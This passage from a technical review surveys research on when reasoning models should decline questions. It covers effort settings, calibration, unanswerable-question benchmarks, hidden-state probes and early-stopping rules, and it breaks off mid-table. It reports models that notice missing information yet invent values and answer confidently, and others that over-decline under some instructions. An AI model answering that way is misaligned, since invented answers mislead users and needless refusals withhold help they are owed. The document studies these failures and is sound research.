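The wording of the instructions affected how often models declined even more than effort did. The researchers told most models to answer only when sure, but dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made them decline over 80% of questions. Without it, GPT-5 mini declined only 37% at low effort. Comparing effort levels is informative only if the instructions stay the same.

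The effect of more thinking also depends on the starting point. Zhao and colleagues compared no or minimal thinking with the lowest thinking setting, which used a few hundred tokens per question. The table gives the SimpleQA results, with scores at λ = 1 and r = 0.

| Model | Right, without → with thinking | Wrong, without → with thinking | Score, without → with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
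| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | −4.4 → 26.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | −67.4 → −18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | −73.3 → −26.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | −14.5 → −20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | −16.5 → −25.7 |

GPT-5 gained 31 points from its first few hundred tokens of thinking and lost about six from the next few thousand. Experiments on the same model can therefore show a large benefit if they compare thinking with no thinking, and harm if they compare low effort with high effort. Qwen3-8B gained almost as much as GPT-5 mini with no increase in knowledge, because thinking made it decline two-thirds of the questions instead of a fifth.

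Tests of GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool give the clearest evidence that missing information is the obstacle. On 200 questions about facts that are hard to find, more thinking with search raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 points. A policy could therefore give the model a larger budget only when it can search.

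Sample size accounts for some of the disagreement over accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report no consistent trend in GPT-5's accuracy because they required a gain of more than 2 points at each step up in effort. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, GPT-5's accuracy was 37.4% at low effort, 38.9% at medium and 40.7% at high. Neither step would meet the 2-point requirement, but together they add about 3 points, a gain that is easy to miss with 800 questions. Some newer models gain more from effort. Gemini 3 Pro went from 47.1% at low effort to 55.9% at high, so longer thinking can help a model recall facts it has already learned.

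### When confidence rises and when it falls

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 statements from United Nations climate reports. Scientists had labeled each statement with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and the model had to guess the label. The researchers also used 1,053 substances and other exposures that an international cancer agency had sorted by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

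On the climate statements, accuracy was 41.7% without thinking and peaked at 45.0% with a small budget of 64 to 192 tokens. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and recovered to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. On the cancer labels, accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began thinking, and was 62.2% at the maximum budget. The model also became more overconfident. On climate, it overstated the experts' confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% at 384 tokens. On cancer, the figure rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

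The model was estimating how sure the experts were, not how sure it was of its own answers, and its estimates were too high. Lacombe and colleagues call this a loss of calibration, but a policy that relies on the model's confidence in its own answers could be unaffected. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, and choosing the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates the difference between them.

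Search raised the same model's accuracy on the climate statements from 45.0% to 88.3%. But the published reports print the confidence labels next to the statements, so the model may have found the answers by searching.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that longer chains of reasoning made models less overconfident. The researchers asked models to list every solution to a problem, such as the course timetables without a clash, or the subsets of a list of numbers that add up to a target. The model then stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared this with recall, the share of valid solutions it had listed.

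The study compared models that write short chains of reasoning with reasoning models from the same families: Qwen3-8B with thinking off and on, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini with o4-mini. On timetables, every short-chain model had a calibration error above 78%. Long chains lowered the error by at least 18 percentage points in each family, and o4-mini's was below 10%. The open models remained badly overconfident. Even with thinking on, Qwen3-8B found only about 10% of the valid timetables in one test, and its calibration error was 77%.

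Only the Qwen comparison uses the same model on both sides, so training may explain part of the difference in the other two families. Longer chains also had lower confidence, but harder problems produce both. A stronger test interrupted the model's thinking at set points within each chain and recorded its answer at each point. As the chains got longer, recall rose and confidence fell.

Further thinking produces different results in the two tasks. Finding another valid timetable improves the model's list but also shows that the earlier list was incomplete, so the model has good reason to be less confident that it has found them all. With a climate statement, the model has nothing to search through. It can generate more considerations but cannot check them against the experts' evidence, and if most of these considerations support the statement, its estimate will rise.

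Starting confidence probably also matters. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the short-chain models' confidence was near its maximum for lists that were mostly incomplete, so it could fall much further than it could rise.

### Frontier models in 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2025. Developers of current models usually let customers choose an effort level. The available results suggest that the pattern on factual questions persisted into 2026 but has weakened in at least one of the best models.

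Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on three sets of obscure factual questions without search. Its main measure was the net score, the number of right answers minus wrong ones, which corresponds to λ = 1 and r = 0. Thinking before answering raised the net score. A higher effort setting then added some right answers but more wrong ones, so the net score fell. On questions in 12 languages, high effort again gave the most right answers but a slightly lower net score. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA. The best effort level therefore depends on the penalty for errors. The higher setting is better if errors carry no penalty, but not if a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains.

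Claude Fable 5.2, the top model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), does not show this trade-off at its three highest settings. The wrong-answer figures in the table are accuracy minus the net score, so rounding could shift them by about a point. The last column includes partly correct answers as well as declined questions.

| Effort level | Right | Net score | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
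| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 10% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 9% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

More effort gave slightly more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the highest setting scores at least as well as the others whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, if token use is ignored. But all three settings allow long thinking. The largest changes in GPT-5 came between no thinking and low effort, a range these figures don't cover.

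OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about the same at high and extra high effort, with net scores of 44 and 43 on an earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. Accuracy can also level off on harder questions. All Things How, a technology site, lists Claude Opus 4.7's results on Humanity's Last Exam as 43.0% at low effort, 53.2% at high, 55.4% at extra high and 54.7% at maximum. Those figures cover only accuracy, so it's unclear from them whether the model also gave more wrong answers or merely declined less.

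Among current models, how often a model declines depends much more on which model it is than on which of the top effort settings it uses. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. In the table, this rate is a little more than half for Fable 5.2 at all three settings. It is 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, so they almost always decline when they don't have the right answer. A low rate doesn't prove that a model is good, since the next lowest rate is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters.

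How often a model declines to answer can also change between versions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and that it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. An effort level or threshold that suited the old version may therefore not suit the new one, even if the new one is more accurate.

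## Unanswerable questions: noticing the problem and answering anyway

A model may have good reason to decline a question it is unlikely to answer correctly, such as a hard competition problem. It may also decline because the question has no single right answer: some information is missing, a premise is false, or nobody knows. More thinking may solve the hard problem, but it can't supply missing information. When information is missing, the best policy is to identify what is missing, decline, and save the remaining tokens.

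### A payphone call with a missing price

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) use a question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but the question doesn't give the rate for the first 16. If that rate is x dollars, the call costs 16x + 20 × 0.20 = 16x + 4 dollars. Since the rate drops to 20 cents, x must be more than 0.20 and the total more than $7.20, but the question doesn't give enough information to narrow the total further.

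According to Li and Gu, reasoning models often write within a few sentences that the first rate is missing. They then invent a rate, repeat the same reasoning for thousands of tokens, and give an exact price, such as $8.00 if the invented rate is 25 cents.

The model's confidence in a forced answer would not reveal the problem, because the arithmetic is easy once the model has picked a rate. Suppose it picks 25 cents, and there is a 30% chance that this was the real rate. The current-answer probability is then 30% even if the arithmetic is certain, and at λ = 1 answering has an expected value of −0.4.

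### Scores on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions, including some with false premises, unclear wording or no known answer. For several mathematics and science sets, the researchers made questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. They tested 20 models. Within the Llama family, increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

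Kirichenko and colleagues' best-known finding is that training models to reason worsened abstention by 24% on average. That figure comes from comparing a DeepSeek-R1 model with the Llama model it was built from, and s1.1-32B with its Qwen original, not from all 20 models. The reasoning models declined to answer less often even in mathematics, their specialty. The researchers also cut off s1.1's thinking at five budgets from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the budget grew, accuracy on answerable questions rose, while abstention recall stayed flat on one set of word problems and fell on another. Raising the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects.

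Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, ran three newer commercial models on six of the datasets. The table gives their recall.

| Why the question has no answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody knows | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Ambiguous description of people | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Opinions differ | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Math problem with missing information | 62% | 68% | 62% |
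| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Answer changed recently | 73% | 36% | 20% |

All three models declined most questions about unknowns and matters of opinion, but they answered about a third of the math problems that had no solution. They never declined a solvable problem, so they had room to be more cautious. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 14 to 56 questions per row, so small differences mean little. The bottom row may also be misleading, because Kirichenko and colleagues label a question unanswerable if its answer changed between two dates in late 2024, and a model trained on later data could know the new answer.

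*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight more recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the researchers replaced the right option with a wrong one, the models declined only 5 percentage points more often on average. ChatGPT Astra showed one of the two clear increases, 11 points, but it had already declined 63% of questions when the right option was present. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra had declined none of them. A model's overall rate of declining therefore shows little about whether it notices a flaw. However, a model that didn't know the right answer would have no reason to react when it was removed.

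### People and models on the same questions

People seem to handle unanswerable questions without extra effort. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) recruited 126 people online and analyzed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions on mathematics or common sense, three of them unanswerable. They pressed a button to say whether the question had a definite answer, then typed either the answer or what was missing.

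The time people spent on answerable and unanswerable questions differed by about 3% (95% interval −13% to +21%). They recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones. They may have been quicker on mathematics questions that had no answer, which makes sense if they stopped calculating once they saw that something was missing.

The researchers then tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All of them declined less reliably than people did. Their reasoning chains were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and the researchers estimated an 85% probability that they were longer. Four of the models averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, despite instructions to stop reasoning immediately and abstain once they found that information was missing.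 Versions of the models without reasoning training showed no clear difference in length.

To find when the models first mentioned the missing information, Tsvilodub and colleagues had another model label each sentence of the chains. The first sentence labeled as mentioning it came within roughly the first quarter of the chain. This estimate may be too early, because the labels were imperfect and a single false label near the start is enough to shift it. For example, if the labeling model wrongly flagged 5% of sentences at random, it would flag at least one of the first 20 in 64% of chains.

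The comparison with people is also imperfect. Both groups were told that some questions might lack an answer, but people saw an example of each type and had to make an explicit choice before they could type. A model could start calculating without making that choice.

### Between noticing and declining

A model that answers the payphone question may have missed the gap in the information, or it may have noticed the gap and answered anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used one judge to check whether the model had recognized that something was missing and another to check whether its final reply declined to answer. Li and Gu did the same for Qwen3-4B on 404 other unanswerable questions. Because replies that declined almost always identified the gap, the table splits the results into three outcomes.

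| Model | Noticed and declined | Noticed but did not decline | Did not notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | About 46% | About 34% | About 20% |

The top two models noticed the gap but didn't decline in 33% and 40% of their failures, so they more often missed the gap. Qwen3-4B noticed it but didn't decline in nearly two-thirds of its failures. The questions and the judges' standards differed between the papers, which may explain much of the variation.

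Some models detect a flaw in a problem but keep reasoning until they reach the token limit. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested five open models on mathematics problems with deleted or contradictory information and capped responses at 10,000 tokens. R1-Distill-Llama-8B correctly declined 17% of the problems, invented an answer to 28%, and reached the cap without finishing on 55%. In one example, the problem used an undefined operation. The model wrote that the definition was missing, guessed at what it might be, and kept returning to the same point.

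For Qwen3-8B, the shares were 47%, 17% and 36%. If R1-Distill-Llama-8B declined whenever it reached the cap, its rate would rise from 17% to 72%, but each extra declined question would use 10,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed chains at intermediate points and asked for an answer. More than half of the chains that had run to the cap could produce a correct "I don't know" when interrupted. Because a long chain is interrupted many times, one such reply is weak evidence that the model had settled on that answer. The researchers therefore also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, and the explanations were often right. But this request reveals that the question has a flaw, so it tests whether the model can find the flaw when told to look.

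Probes on hidden states avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. Accuracy rose as the chains progressed and was above 80% for most models by the end. In Li and Gu's experiments, probes on Qwen3-4B separated the two types with an average AUROC of 0.957. These results show that hidden states contain information about whether a problem is answerable, but not that the model uses it to decide whether to answer. Late in a chain, a probe may partly be detecting what the model has already written about the missing information.

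Changing the instructions gives more direct evidence that models can act on what they notice. Li and Gu added two sentences telling the model to answer if the given information was sufficient and to abstain if it wasn't. Qwen3-4B then declined 74.8% of unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%, and its average reasoning chain on them shrank from 4,524 tokens to 1,647. Accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 90.6% to 90.3%. The weights hadn't changed, so the model had been able to decline these questions all along. But the instruction may have made it search harder for gaps as well as act on them.

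Instructions don't fully solve the problem. The models Liu and colleagues tested were also allowed to say "I don't know", but they still failed on many questions. The researchers found that, partway through a reasoning chain, the models were less confident in writing those words on questions they went on to get wrong. The models may therefore recognize that something is missing but give too little weight to declining, as expected after training that rewards only answers. Training with different rewards can partly correct this.

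### Stating an assumption instead of declining

One objection to these tests is that declining may not be the most helpful reply. A person who asks about the payphone call might prefer "$8.00, assuming 25 cents a minute at first" to a refusal. If the assumption is wrong, they can correct it.

Whether that is better depends on how likely the reader is to catch a wrong assumption. Suppose again that the assumed rate has a 30% chance of being right, with λ = 1 and r = 0.2. If the reader catches a wrong assumption with probability d, the reply is then worth about as much as declining, and otherwise the reader accepts a wrong answer. Stating the assumption is worth

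0.3 + 0.7 × [0.2d − (1 − d)].

The reply is worth more than 0.2 when d, the chance that the reader would catch a wrong assumption, is above about 71%. It is worth 0.36 when d is 90%, but only 0.02 when d is 50%. If the reply doesn't state the assumption, d is zero and the reply is worth −0.4.

Often the model can give a useful answer without guessing. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Guessing the dog's weight could be dangerous. "Multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by 5 mg" is safer, and it lets the owner work out the prescribed amount. For the payphone question, the equivalent is "$4.00 plus 16 times the first rate". When such a reply is available, a policy should set r to the value of that reply, which may be much higher than the value of a bare "I don't know".

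*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewards a model during training for asking for the missing premise, giving a conditional answer, or abstaining, but not for inventing a value. Its tests cover only one turn of conversation, so they don't show whether asking eventually leads to a right answer.

Researchers disagree about how to count these replies. Most use another language model as a judge, and its instructions determine the result. In AbstentionBench, a reply counts as abstaining if it asks for clarification, adds enough caveats, or answers several interpretations. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar prompt but adds "making assumptions" to the list, so "$8.00, assuming 25 cents a minute at first" would probably count as declining. Gu and colleagues told the people who checked their judge to count a reply as an answer if it assumed unstated conditions.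 During training, their judge also counted a "formula with variables" as an answer, so a model that gave the useful reply "16x + 4 dollars" could lose its reward unless it said that information was missing.

The objection doesn't explain the low scores on AbstentionBench, because the benchmark's judge already accepts caveats and conditional answers. Most of the replies it counts as failures should therefore be plain answers with no warning. However, the judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, and its prompt includes the label for whether the model should have abstained, which could influence its verdict. The objection is also weak against Liu and colleagues, because their prompt told the models not to introduce any assumptions.

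The way abstentions are counted can greatly change the result. Moon scored the same model's replies in two ways and found that it abstained on 20% of questions under one and 1% under the other. A designer should therefore record requests for information, conditional answers, stated assumptions and plain refusals separately, and give each its own value before comparing policies.

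## Policies that can end a chain by declining

Most early-stopping methods only decide when to answer. Three methods from 2026 can also give up on a chain partway through. Davidov and colleagues predict whether the final answer will be right. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) requires confidence to rise on a schedule. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* counts phrases that suggest the question lacks information. None of the three penalizes token use, although saving tokens is the main reason to quit early.

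### Declining when the final answer looks wrong

Davidov and colleagues' policy takes four steps to set up and run:

1. Have the model write a full chain for each of a set of questions with known answers, and label each chain by whether its final answer is right.
2. Train a small probe to predict that label from the hidden state at every token.
3. Run the probe on held-out chains and note its lowest reading in each one. To decline 30% of questions, choose the threshold that 30% of these lowest readings fall below.
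4. On a new question, read the probe before every token. Decline if the reading is below the threshold, and otherwise write the next token. If the chain ends without a low reading, submit its answer.

In the theory, the threshold is r. But the probes were miscalibrated in every setting, so a reading of 0.3 did not mean a 30% chance of success. Setting the threshold to decline a target share of questions avoids this problem, because the probe then only has to rank chains well. This method uses the lowest reading from each held-out chain, so it also accounts for the many chances a noisy probe has to dip below the threshold. When the researchers set the threshold on a random half of the test questions, the share declined in the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. But meeting the target doesn't show whether the declined questions were worth declining. To judge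 that, a designer has to convert readings into real probabilities and compare them with r.

The researchers tested two small models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the competition problems in OlympiadBench. The baselines decided once per question, either before the first token or after 100 tokens. The table shows right and wrong answers per 100 questions, and scores at λ = 1 and r = 0, when each method declined 90% of questions.

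| Model and policy | Selective accuracy | Right | Wrong | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3, answer everything | 16% | 16 | 84 | −68 |
| Phi-3, best baseline | 34% | 3.4 | 6.6 | −3.2 |
| Phi-3, probe at every token | 64% | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, answer everything | 43% | 43 | 57 | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, best baseline | 75% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, probe at every token | 91% | 9.1 | 0.9 | 8.2 |

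For Phi-3, only probing at every token did better than declining all 100 questions. Qwen reached 91% but lost 34 right answers. On the paper's scale, where a wrong answer scores 0, declining 90% of questions beats answering everything only if r is above about 0.38 for Qwen and 0.11 for Phi-3.

These models write ordinary step-by-step solutions, which are much shorter than a reasoning model's chains. When the policy declined 60% to 80% of grade-school problems, it did so after an average of 16 to 34 tokens. The results therefore show that a probe can spot many failures early in a short solution, but not how well it would work 10,000 tokens into a long one. The probes also transferred between datasets, and one trained on grade-school problems did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself.

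A higher r makes the model decline more questions and, according to Davidov and colleagues, saves more computation. On grade-school problems, their curves show selective accuracy rising from 92% with 10% of questions declined to 99% with 90% declined, which contradicts their claim that a lower r gives higher selective accuracy. Lowering r increases coverage, and with it the number of right answers submitted.

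In unusual cases, raising r can lower the share of submitted answers that are right, even with exact forecasts. Suppose 100 chains have a steady 60% chance of ending right. Another 100 start at 40%, and later 25 of them rise to 100% while 75 fall to 20%. With r = 0.3, the model submits the steady chains and the 25 that rose, and 68% of its answers are right. With r = 0.5, it declines all the chains at 40% before any can rise, and only 60% of its answers are right.

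### The case for a token price

If tokens are free, a model loses nothing by finishing a chain before it decides whether to decline. Suppose forecasts are exact and a wrong answer scores 0, and let Q be the forecast just before the model submits its answer. Waiting until then is worth, on average,

E[max(Q, r)] ≥ r,

where r is what quitting earlier earns. Waiting is strictly better if there is any chance that Q will end up above r. The same argument works with an error cost, if we replace Q with the value of submitting.

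This does not contradict Davidov and colleagues' proofs, which compare their rule with other policies. One proof covers a single decision at a fixed token. That differs from deciding just before each submission, because some chains will have ended before that token and others will have a long way to go. Chen and Li decide after the model has finished its answer, but none of Davidov and colleagues' baselines does.

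Another proof shows that their rule is the best of all possible policies, but only if the underlying model already earns the highest possible reward. If right answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, such a model correctly answers every question that has a right answer within the length limit. It has no reason to give up on a chain partway. The theorem therefore has little relevance to real models, which need the option to decline because they make mistakes.

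A token price gives the model a reason to quit early. If N tokens remain and each costs c, declining now beats finishing the chain and then deciding when

cN > E[max(Q, r)] − r.

Suppose r = 0.5, and the chain has a 5% chance of reaching Q = 0.9 and otherwise ends at 0. The right side is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. If the penalty is 0.02 per thousand tokens, the model should finish the chain when fewer than 1,000 tokens remain and quit when more do. The probability of a correct final answer is 4.5%, far below r, but that doesn't justify quitting a chain that is nearly done. The model could also continue for a while and decline later, which makes continuing slightly more attractive than this comparison implies.

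A designer might try to save tokens by setting r higher than the fallback is really worth, but this can make the model decline chains it should finish. Suppose two chains each have a 45% chance of ending right, one with 200 tokens left and the other with 20,000. Suppose also that declining is worth 0.4 and each token carries a penalty of 0.00002. Finishing the short chain and submitting is worth 0.45 − 0.004 = 0.446, so the model should finish it. Finishing the long one is worth only 0.45 − 0.4 = 0.05, so the model should decline. Raising r to 0.5 would make it decline both. Davidov and colleagues recognize that the model should be slower to decline a nearly solved question, and suggest letting r vary with the state of the chain. A per-token penalty would achieve much of that effect while leaving r as the value of the fallback.

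Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, set an explicit penalty for each token, though their model can only answer or continue. They let a model write complete chains, force an answer after every paragraph, and grade each answer. They then train a stopping policy to maximize accuracy minus the total penalty. Across several models and mathematics benchmarks, the policy shortened chains by 20% to 60% with little loss of accuracy. For one model, whose chains averaged 5,182 tokens on validation problems, they tried penalties of up to 0.1 per thousand tokens. At 0.1, the penalty for a full chain of average length would be about half the reward for a right answer.

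They also prove that a fixed threshold on the current-answer probability can fall short of the best policy by any factor, even if the probability is exact. For example, two chains may both currently have a 50% chance of being right, and a fixed threshold has to treat them the same even if only one would improve with more thinking. This kind of training would need no new chains to include the option to decline, since declining at any point earns r minus the tokens used so far.

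A designer can set the price, c, by dividing the cost of a token by the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth $1 and a thousand tokens cost 2 cents, c is 0.02 per thousand tokens. If users are waiting, c should also account for the delay.

### Requiring confidence to rise on a schedule

At the end of each paragraph of reasoning, Wang and colleagues' policy measures a signal, such as the model's confidence in an answer it is forced to give at that point. The model answers if the signal reaches an upper threshold, declines if it is at or below a lower one, and otherwise continues reasoning.

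The upper threshold is constant, but the lower one rises with the length of the chain. A constant lower threshold would catch only chains whose confidence drops. It would miss a chain that stays at 50% for thousands of tokens without making progress. The rising threshold follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−k(n − sB))).

Here n is the number of tokens so far and B is the token cap. The threshold rises from about l to about u and is halfway between them when the chain has used a share s of the cap. The parameter k sets how steeply the threshold rises. The table shows the curve for a cap of 10,000 tokens, with l = 0, u = 0.9, s = 0.5 and k = 0.001.

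| Tokens so far | Confidence needed to continue |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 4% |
| 4,000 | 24% |
| 5,000 | 45% |
| 6,000 | 66% |
| 8,000 | 86% |

With this curve, a chain that stays at 50% confidence continues until about 5,200 tokens and then ends in a decline.

Wang and colleagues suggest setting u equal to the upper threshold, which makes the two exits nearly meet at the cap. Under the best policy, they would meet at the one-shot threshold, which is 60% when λ = 1 and r = 0.2. If the upper threshold is 90%, a chain with a calibrated confidence of 70% at 8,000 tokens has to end in a decline, which is worth 0.2, although answering would be worth 0.4.

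To set the thresholds, the researchers use a validation set of questions with known answers, which in their main test was 50 AIME problems. For each question they store a full chain, along with the forced answer and the signal at every paragraph break. They can then replay any thresholds on the stored chains and measure two losses:

- **Upper loss:** 1 if the chain leaves through the upper exit with a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the wrong-submission rate, except that it leaves out wrong answers forced at the cap.
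- **Lower loss:** if the chain leaves through the lower exit, the share of the remaining checkpoints, including the current one, at which a forced answer would have been right. If there are ten and the answer would have been right at three, the loss is 0.3.

A policy can have this lower loss and still lose many right answers. Suppose a policy declines half of all questions with ten checkpoints left, and the model would have found the right answer to each declined question at the last checkpoint. The average loss is only 5%, although the policy has given up right answers to half the questions. For policies that always answer, Dong and colleagues use a stricter measure, which counts every question that the full chain would have got right and the policy got wrong.

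### What the risk limits guarantee

The designer chooses a limit for each loss. Thresholds that meet the limits on 50 questions may have done so by luck, so Wang and colleagues add a correction to each measured loss:

√( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Here n is the number of validation questions and δ is the accepted chance that the true loss is above the corrected figure. With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the correction is 0.15, so no threshold could meet a 10% limit, even with no errors in validation. Meeting it would take at least 116 questions. This formula works for any loss between 0 and 1, but the upper loss is always 0 or 1, so a designer could use an exact binomial bound instead. With that bound, 22 questions without an error would be enough, because a policy with a true error rate of 10% has less than a 10% chance of getting through 22 questions without one.

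The correction is valid for one set of thresholds chosen in advance. If a designer tries 100 candidates and keeps the best, a standard remedy is to divide δ by 100, which raises the correction for 50 questions to 0.26. Wang and colleagues describe this adjustment but don't use it in their experiments. They choose the upper threshold first and then the lower one, preferring passing candidates that waste the fewest tokens after the first right answer or on wrong answers. Across 40 random splits of the AIME problems, the corrected thresholds kept losses on the test questions below their limits. Without the correction, many runs exceeded the limits, especially at the lower exit.

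The method also assumes that risk is monotone, meaning that a stricter upper threshold never raises the average loss. A stricter threshold can raise the loss on an individual chain. In the problem about multiples of 3 and 5, the model might be 85% confident in the right answer, 401, and later 92% confident in a wrong one, 467. It would answer correctly with a threshold of 80% and wrongly with a threshold of 90%. If such cases were common, a stricter threshold could produce more errors.

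Adding the lower exit can raise the error rate among submitted answers if it removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, as Wang and colleagues warn. Suppose the upper exit alone submits 80 answers to 100 questions, and 8 of them are wrong. If the lower exit then removes 40 right answers and 2 wrong ones, 6 of the remaining 38 are wrong, and the error rate rises from 10% to 16%. The wrong-submission rate at the upper exit, measured over all 100 questions, falls from 8% to 6%. A lower exit can never raise this second rate, because it only takes answers away. A designer should therefore decide which of the two rates the limit applies to.

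### When the lower exit saves tokens

The lower exit is most useful when the model cannot solve many of the questions. Wang and colleagues combined AIME problems with GPQA science questions and sorted them by whether Qwen3-8B answered them correctly with its full budget. They built test sets with different ratios of solvable to unsolvable questions.

At 3:1, most of the token savings came from the upper exit, and the lower exit added little. At 1:1 and 1:3, the upper exit alone saved few tokens, because many chains never became confident enough to answer and ran to the cap. Adding the lower exit reduced token use with similar accuracy. Most chains on solvable questions ended at the upper exit, and most on unsolvable questions ended at the lower one.

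The lower exit can save a larger share of tokens when more questions are unsolvable. Suppose solvable chains stop at 4,000 tokens with or without it, while unsolvable chains stop at 5,000 with it and run to a 10,000-token cap without it. With three solvable questions for every unsolvable one, adding the lower exit reduces the average from 5,500 tokens to 4,250, or by 23%. With the ratio reversed, it reduces the average from 8,500 to 4,750, or by 44%. Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures count declined questions as wrong, so they omit any value the fallback has. If r were above 0, the lower exit would also gain r on each unsolvable question that would otherwise have received a wrong answer, and would avoid the penalty for that error.

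The schedule fails most clearly when the validation chains are shorter than the chains in use. If validation problems usually take 4,000 tokens, the best schedule may require high confidence by 6,000, so a harder problem that needs 12,000 will end in a decline just as the model is making progress. When the researchers tested this change, the lower loss exceeded its limit even with the correction. The upper loss was controlled better, except when the signal was the token count. When they instead calibrated on AIME and tested on GPQA, or the reverse, the corrected thresholds kept both losses within their limits.

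### Counting phrases about missing information

The two rules in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* are designed for questions that can't be answered because they leave out something needed to answer them. Both rules need only the text of the chain.

The researchers built a list of 102 phrases, such as "cannot determine" and "missing information". They had four models answer 200 grade-school problems and the same problems reduced to their final question, then looked for phrases that distinguished the two sets of chains. They left out "wait" and "maybe", which are also common in chains on ordinary questions. They calibrated the rules for each model by running it on 200 well-posed questions. Calibration requires no unanswerable questions, so a designer doesn't have to guess what flaws users' questions will have. When a rule stops a chain, the system can decline or ask for the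 missing information.

The first rule is a renewal test, which treats the phrases as events arriving over time. The calibration chains give the average gap between phrases, μ, and the standard deviation of the gaps, σ. After t tokens, a chain on an ordinary question should contain about t/μ phrases. If it contains N, the test computes

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³),

which is roughly normally distributed on ordinary questions if t is large. Suppose μ and σ are both 500 tokens. After 1,000 tokens we would expect two phrases, with a standard deviation of 1.41. Five phrases give a Z of 2.1, and six give 2.8.

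The rule checks every 250 tokens, so it has several chances to stop a chain by mistake. If the eight checks were independent, a false-stop rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/8), or 0.64%, at each check would give an overall rate of 5%. The rule therefore stops a chain only when Z reaches about 2.49, which takes six phrases. The researchers treat this as an approximation because neither the phrases in a real chain nor the checks are independent. They also base the number of checks on the median calibration chain, so longer chains get more checks than the calculation assumes.

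The maximum rule avoids these assumptions. At every check, it divides the number of phrases by the number of tokens so far, and it records the highest value each calibration chain reaches. With 200 chains and a false-stop limit of 5%, the threshold is the 191st smallest of these maximums. If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 10/201, just under 5%. The guarantee covers all the checks together because the rule compares each chain's highest value.

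The table shows average results for 12 open models, with every rule calibrated on grade-school problems at a 5% limit. Each cell gives the share of well-posed questions stopped by mistake, followed by the share of flawed questions detected. The length limit is a baseline that stops unusually long chains.

| Test questions | Renewal test | Maximum rule | Length limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
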